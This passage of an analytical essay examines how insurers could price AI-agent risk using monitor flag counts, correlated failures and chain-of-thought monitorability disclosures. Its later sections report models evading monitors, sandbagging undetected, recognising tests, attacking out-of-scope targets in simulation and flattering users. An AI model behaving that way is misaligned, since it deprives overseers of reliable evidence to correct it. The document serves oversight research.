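An auditor who reads only flagged conversations learns nothing about the 250 harmful ones that the monitor missed. Those are among the 997,000 unflagged conversations, at a rate of about one in 4,000. Reading 5,000 unflagged conversations would take an auditor four working weeks and turn up about one harmful conversation on average. There is a 28 per cent chance that the auditor would find none, and could then easily conclude that the monitor misses nothing.

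Finding exactly one missed conversation wouldn't help much either, because it would be consistent with anywhere from about 5 to 1,100 misses a month. If the monitor correctly flags 1,000 conversations a month, its sensitivity could be anywhere from under 50 per cent to over 99 per cent.

Inserting known test cases is more efficient. A tester adds 400 harmful conversations to those the monitor reads and excludes them from the official count. If the monitor flags 320, its measured sensitivity is 80 per cent, and the true figure is between about 76 and 84 per cent, allowing for chance error. With specificity at 99.8 per cent, the estimated failure rate varies only from 0.119 to 0.132 per cent across that range, which is precise enough for pricing.

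This precision assumes that the test cases resemble real failures. Testers tend to think of obvious ones, such as an agent that insults a customer. Trout and colleagues warn that agents often fail silently, producing wrong answers that look plausible while the system appears healthy. A false warranty term in a polite, fluent reply is harder to spot than an insult. If the monitor caught only 40 per cent of real failures, the true rate would be about 0.25 per cent, twice the estimate, and running more unrealistic tests would not reveal the error. Testers could reduce the problem by copying failures from customer complaints, which the monitor did not select. Even a good set of test cases goes out of date, because the monitor's sensitivity can change as the agent and its users change.

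An insurer that accepts these limits can still price the agent's common mistakes. If the estimate is too low by half, the insurer loses money for a year and then raises the premium.

### What a clean record proves

The frayed cord is different because the insurer may have no cases to count. Suppose reviewers read every flag for a month and find no answer that could have killed someone. An observed rate of zero across the agent's million conversations sounds impressive.

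Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much such a record proves. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of a dangerous answer, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that the record can't rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With a million conversations, the limit is 3 per million. But the monitor catches only 80 per cent of harmful conversations, so the limit has to be divided by 0.8, which raises it to 3.75 per million. At 12 million conversations a year, the month without flags is compatible with up to 45 dangerous answers a year.

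The figure of 45 is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. If one in 100 dangerous answers led to an injury and a $1 million claim, 45 such answers would cost an average of $450,000 a year. That is 80 per cent of the $561,600 premium calculated earlier for all the agent's failures together. The insurer has to set a price, but can't tell from the record whether to add $450,000 or nothing.

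The calculation also makes several generous assumptions. It treats conversations as independent, although one bad instruction could affect thousands of them, and it assumes that the agent, its customers and their questions stay the same for the rest of the year. It also assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous answer the monitor flags, and that the monitor catches lethal advice as reliably as false promises. That last assumption is doubtful if testers had few examples of lethal advice to test it with. If the monitor catches only 20 per cent of such advice, the limit rises from 45 to 180.

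Waiting for more data would take too long. The retailer would need 450 million conversations without a dangerous answer to show, with the same confidence, that the agent gives fewer than one such answer in ten years. Collecting them would take more than 37 years at the present volume, and the retailer won't be using the same model by then.

Near misses are more informative than losses because they happen more often. The retailer's agent might answer 200 safety questions a month that it should have passed to a person. Most of the answers will be correct, and none may ever hurt anyone, but the insurer can count them and see whether a new rule reduces their number.

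Pooling records could also help. If 40 similar retailers each had a clean year, their combined 480 million conversations would pass the 450 million mark. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of incidents and near misses, and they cite anaesthesia, where pooled malpractice claims led to safer practice and lower premiums. But they doubt companies will volunteer embarrassing near misses, and they cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information. They therefore want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents.

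Pooling has a more basic limitation. Each of the 40 retailers' records is most useful for judging the others if their agents are alike, for example because they run on the same model. But retailers with similar agents are also the most likely to fail together, so their clean records can't be counted as 40 independent ones.

### When policyholders fail together

An insurer with 1,000 policyholders, each facing a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a year, would pay for an average of 10 losses a year. If the risks are independent, it would pay for 20 or more in only about one year in 300.

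Suppose that 600 of the policyholders use the same model, and their whole risk comes from a hidden defect in it. The defect has a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year, and if it does, all 600 have a loss. The other 400 keep their independent 1 per cent risks. The average is still 10 losses a year, 6 from the defect (1 per cent of 600) and 4 from the others.

| | Independent risks | Shared defect |
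|---|---|---|
| Each policyholder's chance of a loss | 1% a year | 1% a year |
| Average number of losses | 10 a year | 10 a year |
| Losses in an ordinary year | about 10 | about 4 |
| Losses in the one-in-200 year | 19 | 604 |
| Cost of that year | $19 million | $604 million |

The insurer can't tell which situation it is in from any policyholder's failure rate, because the rate is 1 per cent in both. Perfect monitors or proof that each company had counted correctly wouldn't help. Reading all of one company's transcripts would show how its agent behaves, but not how many other policyholders depend on the same model.

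Past results would be misleading, because in 99 years out of 100 the insurer with the shared defect has only about 4 losses and looks better run than its competitor with 10. It has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without the defect causing losses. The rule of three also applies to the defect, but the 600 policyholders who share it together provide only one observation a year. Ten years without losses from the defect therefore can't rule out a yearly chance as high as 26 per cent.

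Correlation also raises the price. The average loss is $10,000 per policyholder in both cases, but the insurer has to hold capital for a bad year. If investors want 8 per cent a year on that capital, the $19 million held for the independent risk costs about $1,500 per policyholder, and the $604 million held for the correlated risk costs about $48,000. A careful insurer would therefore charge under $12,000 for the independent risk and nearly $60,000 for the correlated one, before expenses. The pricing formula has an accumulation factor to account for this, but the insurer can't set it by studying the retailer alone.

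The insurer needs a list of the model each policyholder uses. This is also an aggregate, and model providers could supply it with their other telemetry. The insurer could then limit how many of each provider's customers it accepts. If the 1,000 policyholders were spread evenly over ten models with unrelated defects, the one-in-200 year would bring 100 losses instead of 604.

### How concentrated the market is

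An insurer would struggle to find ten equally popular models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80 per cent of the market. If an insurer's customers resembled that market, at least 267 of every 1,000 would use the same provider.

The 80 per cent figure is better read as a share of the market than as a measured share of agents. Trout and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of deployments and in another as a share of the market for business access to models. These can differ, because a few large customers can dominate a market without running most of the agents. Trout and colleagues also list the share of deployed agents that depend on these three providers among the things that nobody systematically tracks.

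Agents share other dependencies besides models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60 per cent of the cloud computing that agents run on. A fault in a popular application can also affect all its users. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have exposed customer data. A single court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for something they had all considered safe. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

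Agents might also cause losses by reacting to one another. Trout and colleagues compare this to flash crashes, which trading programs cause by responding to each other's sales. If the retailer's agent negotiated with suppliers' agents, each could behave sensibly on its own, yet together they could push a price to an absurd level. An insurer that knew every company's model provider would still miss this risk, because the loss depends on how the companies' agents interact.

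Evidence that shared failures will be expensive is still limited. Trout and colleagues say that researchers, not attackers, found most of the documented vulnerabilities, and that attacks able to spread across many agents haven't yet caused a major loss. They judge the current accumulation risk low or manageable, though they expect this to change quickly. Providers also run several families of models that fail in different ways, and they patch faults fast.

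Most application developers keep a second provider ready in case their main one fails, according to Trout and colleagues. This protects them well against outages, which everyone notices, but much less well against wrong answers, because a company won't switch until it realises something is wrong. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users, and withdrew it about a week later. No automatic switch would have detected a problem during that week.

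### Who would pay for a shared failure

Insurers currently control accumulation risk with exclusions and low coverage limits, in the tens of millions of dollars per policy. Trout and colleagues accept both as a start, but they want insurers to learn to price the risk, beginning with scenario models. To build one, a modeller describes a specific event, works out who would suffer losses and for how long, and estimates the total.

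In an invented scenario, a faulty update makes agents approve refunds without checking them. If 600 companies as busy as the retailer use the model, and 1 per cent of conversations end in a wrongful $50 refund, the losses come to $10 million a day. They reach $70 million if the provider withdraws the update after a week, as OpenAI did with the flattering model, and $300 million if it takes a month. The modeller can't know whether such an update will ever happen, but the insurer can use the scenario to estimate how much capital it might need and how much it would save by detecting the fault sooner.

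Scenarios of this kind already help insurers plan for cyber attacks. For AI, Trout and colleagues want modellers to include the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years, and want regulators to encourage the work. A scenario can't include a failure that nobody has imagined, so insurers would still need a margin for surprises.

Trout and colleagues also propose ways to make shared failures smaller. Circuit breakers could slow or isolate large groups of agents when they behave strangely, much as stock exchanges halt trading. Firewalls could stop malicious instructions from spreading from one company's agents to another's. Because these measures would protect everyone, no single company has enough reason to pay for them. Insurers might, since they would pay fewer claims. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures that emerge among many agents.

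For the largest losses, they suggest sharing the cost in several ways:

- AI developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its members. Each member would have a reason to watch the others' safety practices, because it would help pay for their disasters.
- Insurers could sell catastrophe bonds. Investors earn interest in normal years and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs.
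- Governments could promise to pay for losses above a set amount.

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could survive an AI catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but that governments would have to cover most of the losses from anything much larger. They point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers stopped covering terrorism, and construction projects and airlines came to a halt until governments stepped in. A public guarantee agreed in advance could prevent a similar panic, but if it were free, it would also reduce insurers' incentive to limit how many customers of each AI provider they insure. These proposals have not yet been worked out in detail.

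Contracts have to settle whether a shared failure counts as one loss or many. Suppose the retailer's agent gives 3,000 customers the same wrong warranty term, at a cost of $1,500 each, and the retailer must bear the first $10,000 of each loss. The insurer pays nothing if each customer counts as a separate loss, but $4.49 million if all 3,000 count as one loss of $4.5 million. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars depended on whether the two plane strikes counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies state what makes AI losses count as one, such as coming from the same bad dataset.

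### Enforcing an exclusion

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the upstream model, and cover the rest, until the industry can absorb shared failures. This would leave the retailer better off than Berkley's wording does. But the insurer would still need evidence of what caused each loss, which an exclusion might seem to make unnecessary.

Suppose the agent tells a customer that her two-year warranty lasts five years. If the model invented the term, the exclusion applies. If the retailer left an old policy in the agent's instructions, or its software looked up the wrong product, the insurer has to pay. The transcript contains the same sentence in all three cases, so a claims investigator would also need the instructions in force that day, the documents the agent retrieved, and the model's version and settings.

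American courts generally expect an insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing logs would often weaken the insurer's case, which gives the retailer another reason not to keep them. Trout and colleagues conclude that without proper logs, such exclusions only move the uncertainty from the policy to the claims process. An insurer that wants to rely on the exclusion should therefore require good logs as a condition of cover.

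Insurers can reduce what they have to prove by writing broader exclusions. Under Berkley's wording, the insurer only has to connect the claim to AI. That is easy when a chatbot gave the advice, but harder when a builder may have used AI for one estimate two years earlier and kept no record of it. A broad exclusion also removes cover for the retailer's ordinary mistakes, which an insurer could have priced from a few hundred flags and test cases.

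The narrower exclusion has a similar flaw if insurers take it literally. Trout and colleagues list hallucinations (invented answers), outages and systemic defects among the upstream failures to exclude. But an invented warranty term is one of the main things the retailer wants to insure against, and Trout and colleagues elsewhere propose measuring how often it happens to price it. An isolated invention doesn't threaten the insurer's solvency. The exclusion would fit its purpose better if it applied only when the same defect affected, say, 50 of the provider's customers within a month. No single company's logs could show that, so insurers would have to compare incidents across companies or get the information from the provider.

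The filing analysts in the Big “I” report expect insurers to split AI exclusions into two kinds, blanket exclusions and ones that restore cover for AI use that a company has disclosed and an outsider can audit. Under the second kind, the retailer's records would help decide whether it had any cover for the house fire.

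## Whether monitors catch the harm they are meant to count

An insurer that makes cover depend on the retailer's records will want to know whether the monitor's count is rising or falling. Suppose the monitor flagged 3,000 of a million conversations in March and 2,500 of a million in September. The retailer asks for a lower premium, but at least five changes could have caused the fall. For March, the table uses the earlier assumptions that 1,250 conversations were harmful and that the monitor caught 80 per cent of them.

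| What changed by September | Harmful conversations | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the March figures) | 1,250 | 1,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| The agent does less harm | 625 | 500 | 125 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| The monitor gets worse | 1,250 | 500 | 750 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| The agent becomes harder to read | 1,250 | 500 | 750 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| The monitor reads only five conversations in six | 1,250 | 833 | 417 | 1,667 | 2,500 |
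| The monitor raises fewer false alarms | 1,250 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 2,500 |

Only a less harmful agent justifies a discount. In three of the other cases, the retailer's figures improve even though it misses more harm than it did in March.

An insurer could rule out some of these explanations quickly. The model provider's bill would show whether the monitor had processed every conversation, and reading a few hundred flags would show whether false alarms had fallen. To check whether the monitor had changed, the retailer could run September's version on March's conversations. If it still flags about 3,000, it probably hasn't changed.

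It is much harder to tell a safer agent from one whose failures are harder to detect, because both produce fewer correct flags from the same monitor. Rerunning the monitor on the 400 test conversations from March wouldn't help, because they haven't changed and it would still catch 320 of them. The testers would need to find new failures by September's agent without using the monitor, for example by comparing the agent's promises with the written warranty.

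### A real count that halved

OpenAI published a count of this kind on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports in the overview that Astra is harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer document on the model's tests and safeguards, explains how OpenAI counted the flags. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn. Another AI model simulated the software tools. OpenAI's monitor then graded every turn from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at that grade and Sol received 73.

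Both models faced the same tasks and the same monitor, so differences in coverage or monitoring don't explain the gap, and it is too large to be mostly luck. OpenAI had recently expanded its list of misbehaviour from 6 categories to 11. This doesn't affect the comparison between these two models, but comparing the new flag rate with one from an earlier system card would be misleading.

The two remaining explanations are the hardest to separate. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and it reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. Suppose every flag was correct and the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious actions, which would put the true number at about 91. If Astra also took 91 such actions but the monitor caught only 37 per cent of them, Astra would have received just 34 flags.

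Astra probably behaved better, because it also did better in tests of what a model does. In simulated office work, it caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 3.4 per cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent for Sol. But the flags don't show how much of the fall in their number comes from better behaviour, so an insurer would be guessing if it halved its estimate of losses on this evidence.

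### Five conditions for monitoring a chain of thought

Developers have worried for some time that they might lose the chain of thought as a source of evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) described the chain of thought as a fragile opportunity for AI safety. The paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, and proposes that developers regularly disclose an indicator for each.

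| Condition | Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning down, and needs to do so for complex tasks | Third-party access and architecture details | Raw reasoning, and details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read the reasoning | Naturalness | An average legibility score, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
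| The reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer | Faithfulness | Scores on several tests, before and after the last stage of training |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor in standard scenarios |
| Reading the reasoning helps the monitor | Uplift | The monitor's results with actions only, with reasoning only, and with both |

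If several indicators get worse at once, the earliest one in the order shows where monitoring first failed. A monitor that misses harm because the reasoning has become unreadable, for example, needs a different remedy from one that misses harm stated in plain English.

The first condition includes architecture because a model could keep writing out its reasoning while depending less on that text. Some experimental models reason partly or wholly in internal states that never become text. News reports suggested that Astra's design lets it do more of its reasoning this way, though OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. An outsider who saw only that Astra still produces a chain of thought could be falsely reassured.

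Checking whether a chain of thought is faithful takes several tests because it can mislead in different ways. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. Suppose a customer insists that her warranty covers the pump, and the retailer's agent agrees, citing a clause. A tester could run the conversation again without her claim. If the agent now says the pump isn't covered, her claim changed the answer, and reasoning that left it out was unfaithful. Testers can also alter the written reasoning to see whether the model uses it, or reword it to see whether the exact wording carries hidden information.

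Uplift matters because the reasoning is costly to preserve and sensitive to share. If the retailer's monitor caught 60 per cent of harmful conversations from the agent's replies and 80 per cent with the reasoning as well, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. If the uplift fell to zero, either the reasoning had stopped being informative or the monitor had become better at catching harm from the replies alone.

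### How Davies and Bearman chose the indicators

They began with 21 candidates and scored each from 1 to 5 on five questions: how informative it is, whether a method of measuring it exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it, and how likely developers are to agree to disclose it. Third-party access to the chain of thought scored highest, with 22 out of 25. The three faithfulness tests scored 19 or 20 each, detection 19, naturalness 18, architecture details 17 and uplift 16.

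Davies and Bearman wanted at least one indicator for each condition, so they passed over some candidates with higher totals than ones they chose. They chose uplift, which scored 16, but not a record of real incidents in which harmful behaviour got past the monitor. That record scored 18, one point less than detection, which they chose instead. They call such incidents the most direct evidence of failure and note that aviation and nuclear power already report them, though they expect developers to resist doing so. An insurer might reasonably prefer incident records to a test score, since they are closer to the events it pays for.

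The one-point difference shouldn't carry much weight. Davies and Bearman define only the scores of 1 and 5, so the scores in between are a matter of judgement. The original version had two authors. One assigned the scores and the other reviewed them. About ten researchers commented on the leading candidates, but nobody scored the list independently.

Davies and Bearman then checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. All three received full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four indicators. A partial mark typically means the company reports on only one method or type of task, puts the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or shares summaries instead of raw data.

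Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set of indicators is feasible, because each one has been reported by at least one company. Their marks support a weaker conclusion, since uplift is the only indicator that any company has fully reported. Even the uplift figures come from different tasks and measures, so a buyer can't use them to compare the companies.

### Scores that outsiders cannot reproduce

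Four of the five indicators measure the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman point out that a third party therefore can't reproduce a developer's scores without the reasoning itself. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to rely on aggregates alone. A developer that reports 80 per cent detection has chosen the test cases, the monitor and the definition of harm, and an outsider couldn't judge those choices from a zero-knowledge proof of the arithmetic.

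Apollo Research ran into this problem when it tested Astra. It could see Astra's chain of thought for two of the three days of testing, and it measured how often the model wrote that it was being tested. Apollo had no access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead. OpenAI could compare Astra with Sol, but outsiders have to trust its result.

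A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the reasoning itself. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising can remove a model's hesitations and changes of mind and make its reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the retailer's provider supplies only summaries, the retailer's monitor is limited in the same way as an outside auditor.

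Developers have good reasons to keep raw reasoning private. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that does not appear in the final answer. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified outsiders, such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. Several developers shared raw reasoning with METR for its assessment in early 2026, and Google DeepMind has said that it may grant such access for specific purposes.

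This arrangement would restore much of the case for using aggregates. The retailer's insurer wouldn't have to read the provider's raw reasoning if an evaluator it trusted had rerun the tests on a sample and published the difference. If the provider refused the evaluator access, the insurer would have little reason to give a discount for the provider's scores.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

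OpenAI published the most detail. It tested Astra with a set of evaluations from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. For each evaluation, OpenAI gave Astra some work to do and then put a question about its behaviour to a separate AI model that acted as the monitor. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the difference disappeared, but in two of the tests it remained.

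Monitors that saw everything, as OpenAI's monitors for Astra do in practice, also did worse overall than they had with Sol. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, but OpenAI warns against reading too much into that improvement. In one test, Astra scored better because it hid its misbehaviour less skilfully, even though it tried just as much to hide it.

OpenAI reports these results as a single score, which combines the share of bad cases the monitor catches with the share of good cases it passes. An insurer can't put that score into the formula for correcting a flag rate. If the score is the product of the two shares, as its name (the square of a geometric mean) implies, the retailer's monitor would get 0.80 whether it passed 99.7 or 99.9 per cent of good cases. Yet 3,000 flags could mean no harmful conversations at the first rate and 2,500 at the second.

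OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. A model with more of this control could hide more from monitors. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid the monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. It also deliberately did badly in tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so the danger may be largely limited to tasks it can do without writing its reasoning down.

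But Astra can do many more such tasks than earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that it may now complete tasks about ten times longer without written reasoning. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Google DeepMind's alignment team, argues that a chain of thought is often unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it, but should be informative on hard ones. As models improve, more tasks become easy. Promising a customer the wrong warranty was probably easy already, so the reasoning may be less useful to the retailer's monitor than to one that looks for elaborate sabotage.

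OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it is more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. That argument is partly circular, because some of the evidence for better behaviour comes from reading a chain of thought that has become less informative. OpenAI also says it won't let the chain of thought become less informative beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are safe. It doesn't say what the limit is, so outsiders can't hold OpenAI to it.

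The other two companies reported milder changes. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June, for Claude Mythos 5, and its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, for Claude Mythos 5.1, as evidence that Anthropic shares OpenAI's concerns. They quote the second as finding slightly more control over the chain of thought than in Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. They also quote Google DeepMind's description of monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models". Google DeepMind added that the reasoning remained legible and informative, and that Argon had no more control over it than Gemini 3.1 Pro did at the same length. Nobody can rank the three companies from these statements, because each used its own tests.

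If written reasoning becomes less useful, monitors could examine a model's internal activity instead. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* on models that had relied on a hint in the question. Some of the models reasoned in text and others in internal states. Monitors that read internal activity were the most consistent, and monitors' success depended more on the task and their level of access than on whether the reasoning was in text. The result is encouraging, but the models were very small by current standards and the tasks were limited to school mathematics and common-sense questions. An outsider checking such a monitor would also need access to the model's internals, which developers guard more closely than transcripts.

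### Honest reasoning and a monitor that works

Davies and Bearman treat faithfulness and detection as separate conditions, but other researchers, including Korbak and colleagues, have used faithfulness tests as a proxy for how well monitoring works. Li and colleagues argue that faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence. Faithfulness depends on how the model's written reasoning relates to its internal computation. Monitorability depends on whether a particular monitor can detect a particular behaviour better than a simple baseline, so it can change when the monitor does.

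In their first experiment, Li and colleagues had AI models look for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern in one model's internal activity that corresponded to identifying a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the written reasoning reflected something the model used.

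A jury of three other AI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For the main model's analyses, the jury's grades matched the human grades in 42 per cent of cases. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched in 53 per cent. Across analyses from three models, the jury graded only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. Two people given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, which means much of the failure lay with the jury.

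The second experiment gave the opposite result. Li and colleagues told a model that an expert favoured a wrong answer, then had a monitor judge whether the model had given in. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, but someone who looked only at the final answers would have done equally well, and seven attempts to locate the cause inside the model failed. The monitor's perfect score is therefore not evidence of whether the written reasoning was faithful.

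The experiments are small, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the first doesn't fully establish faithfulness and that newer models might make better jurors. Their distinction still matters to an insurer. A provider might prove that its model's reasoning is highly faithful, but the retailer's monitor could read that reasoning and miss a false promise because it doesn't have the warranty terms. Even if a monitor catches nearly every false promise, a claims investigator can't assume that the reasoning reliably explains why the agent made one.

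Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about monitoring should list the links the claim depends on, from the model's computation to its reasoning, its answer and the monitor's verdict. Each link would have a label showing whether evidence supports it, evidence fails to support it, or it is only assumed. The retailer could then claim that its monitor detects false promises without implying that it knows why the agent makes them.

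### Activity the monitor never reads

A detection score covers only the activity that reaches the monitor. Davies and Bearman's framework leaves out coverage, meaning how much of the activity is monitored, although they note that outside testers have found weaknesses in coverage. OpenAI has said that its monitoring would probably have caught the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, but it wasn't running at the time.

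If the unread conversations are no riskier than the rest, the share of harm that the monitor catches is its coverage multiplied by its sensitivity. With five-sixths coverage and 80 per cent sensitivity, the retailer catches 67 per cent. But the unread conversations may well be riskier, for example because they come from a new service that nobody has connected to the monitor. If they contain half the harm, the retailer catches only 40 per cent. An insurer therefore needs to know which conversations are unread as well as how many.

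With Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all activity in which the model uses tools, both inside the company and among customers. This is a large improvement on its earlier coverage, which included employees' coding work and many training runs. A retailer would still be mistaken to rely on this kind of provider monitor, because an agent can invent a warranty term without using tools, and OpenAI designed the system to detect models exceeding their authority, not bad customer service.

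### Pressure to lower the count

A flag count becomes less trustworthy once money depends on it. If the insurer offered a discount for fewer flags, the retailer could earn it by making the monitor less strict. The retailer could also lower the count without meaning to cheat, if its staff tried new instructions for the agent every week and kept whichever version got the fewest flags. Some versions would get fewer flags because the agent made fewer false promises, and others because it phrased them in a way the monitor didn't detect. The staff wouldn't know which had happened. To guard against this, the retailer could give the insurer figures from a second monitor that the staff never use to choose instructions.

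Developers face the same problem during training. Davies and Bearman warn that if training penalises certain content in the chain of thought, a model may learn to keep its bad intentions out of that text while still acting on them. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, but Astra's control over its reasoning increased during training, and OpenAI is still investigating why. Davies and Bearman gave disclosure of such pressure the top score for informativeness and the bottom score for outside verification, so they left it off their list. An embedded evaluator with access to the training records could check such a disclosure.

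To make gaming harder, Davies and Bearman specify what developers should report but not which tests they should run. They also expect inconsistencies between indicators to reveal gaming, such as a faithfulness score that improves while more harm gets past the monitor. But developers who choose their own tests can choose flattering ones, and differing tests make companies harder to compare, a problem Davies and Bearman complain about. A better compromise might be for an outside evaluator to set the tests, keep them secret and replace them regularly.

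### Models that behave differently under test

Measurements of sensitivity usually come from tests, which models increasingly recognise. Apollo found that Astra wrote about being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognised the tests and time was short.

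Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation, where it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute can't yet tell whether the model would have done the same to real targets.

Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did for its flag count, reduces the problem of models recognising tests but doesn't remove it. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those cases, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but OpenAI could exclude only the cases in which a model had written down its suspicion, and Astra writes less than Sol, so the exclusion may have missed more of Astra's cases.

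Tests in which the tester tells the model to misbehave have a similar problem. A monitor may catch a model that misbehaves when told to but miss one that does so without being told, or the reverse. This is another reason for the retailer to check its monitor against failures found through customer complaints.

### Figures to report with a flag rate

An insurer could interpret the retailer's September count much better if four other figures came with it.

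| Companion figure | The retailer's September report |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The monitor read all 1,000,000 conversations, and the provider's bill agrees |
| Sensitivity, with its date | On 12 September, the monitor caught 160 of 400 recent failures by the current agent (40 per cent, down from 80 per cent in March) |
| Monitor version | The model, instructions and threshold are the same as in March |
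| Changes of definition | None since March |

The version should describe the monitor in daily use. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose any important difference between that monitor and the one they tested. If the retailer changes the monitor or the definition of harm, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a month so the insurer can see how much of any change in the count comes from the switch.

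Suppose an auditor also reads 300 of the 2,500 flagged conversations and finds 60 harmful ones, which implies about 500 correct flags overall. At 40 per cent sensitivity, the agent had about 1,250 harmful conversations in September, the same as in March. Allowing for chance error, the figure could be between roughly 950 and 1,600, well above the 625 that would have justified a discount. Since the monitor hasn't changed, the agent has most likely become harder for it to read, and the insurer should ask the model provider what it changed between March and September.

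## Whether the verifier is independent

The insurer can ask the model provider what it changed, but the provider has an interest in the answer, so the insurer would prefer an outside evaluator to check it. The evaluator's opinion is weaker evidence if the provider chose and paid the evaluator, or decided what it could see and publish. Even an evaluator with no ties to the provider can miss a problem if it reads the transcripts with the same AI model that missed it the first time. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the other two.

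### The September pledges and the Forum's conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman then promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", according to an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The phrase is imprecise because different employees have different levels of access.

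AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, is more exact. It sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
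- Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- The company doesn't retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering findings, and the evaluator can count on its funding even then.
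- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The exceptions protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

More than 100 people signed the letter in a personal capacity. Several of them run organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they would gain from generous terms, though that doesn't make the terms unreasonable. A bigger weakness is that the letter protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them.

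### METR at Anthropic

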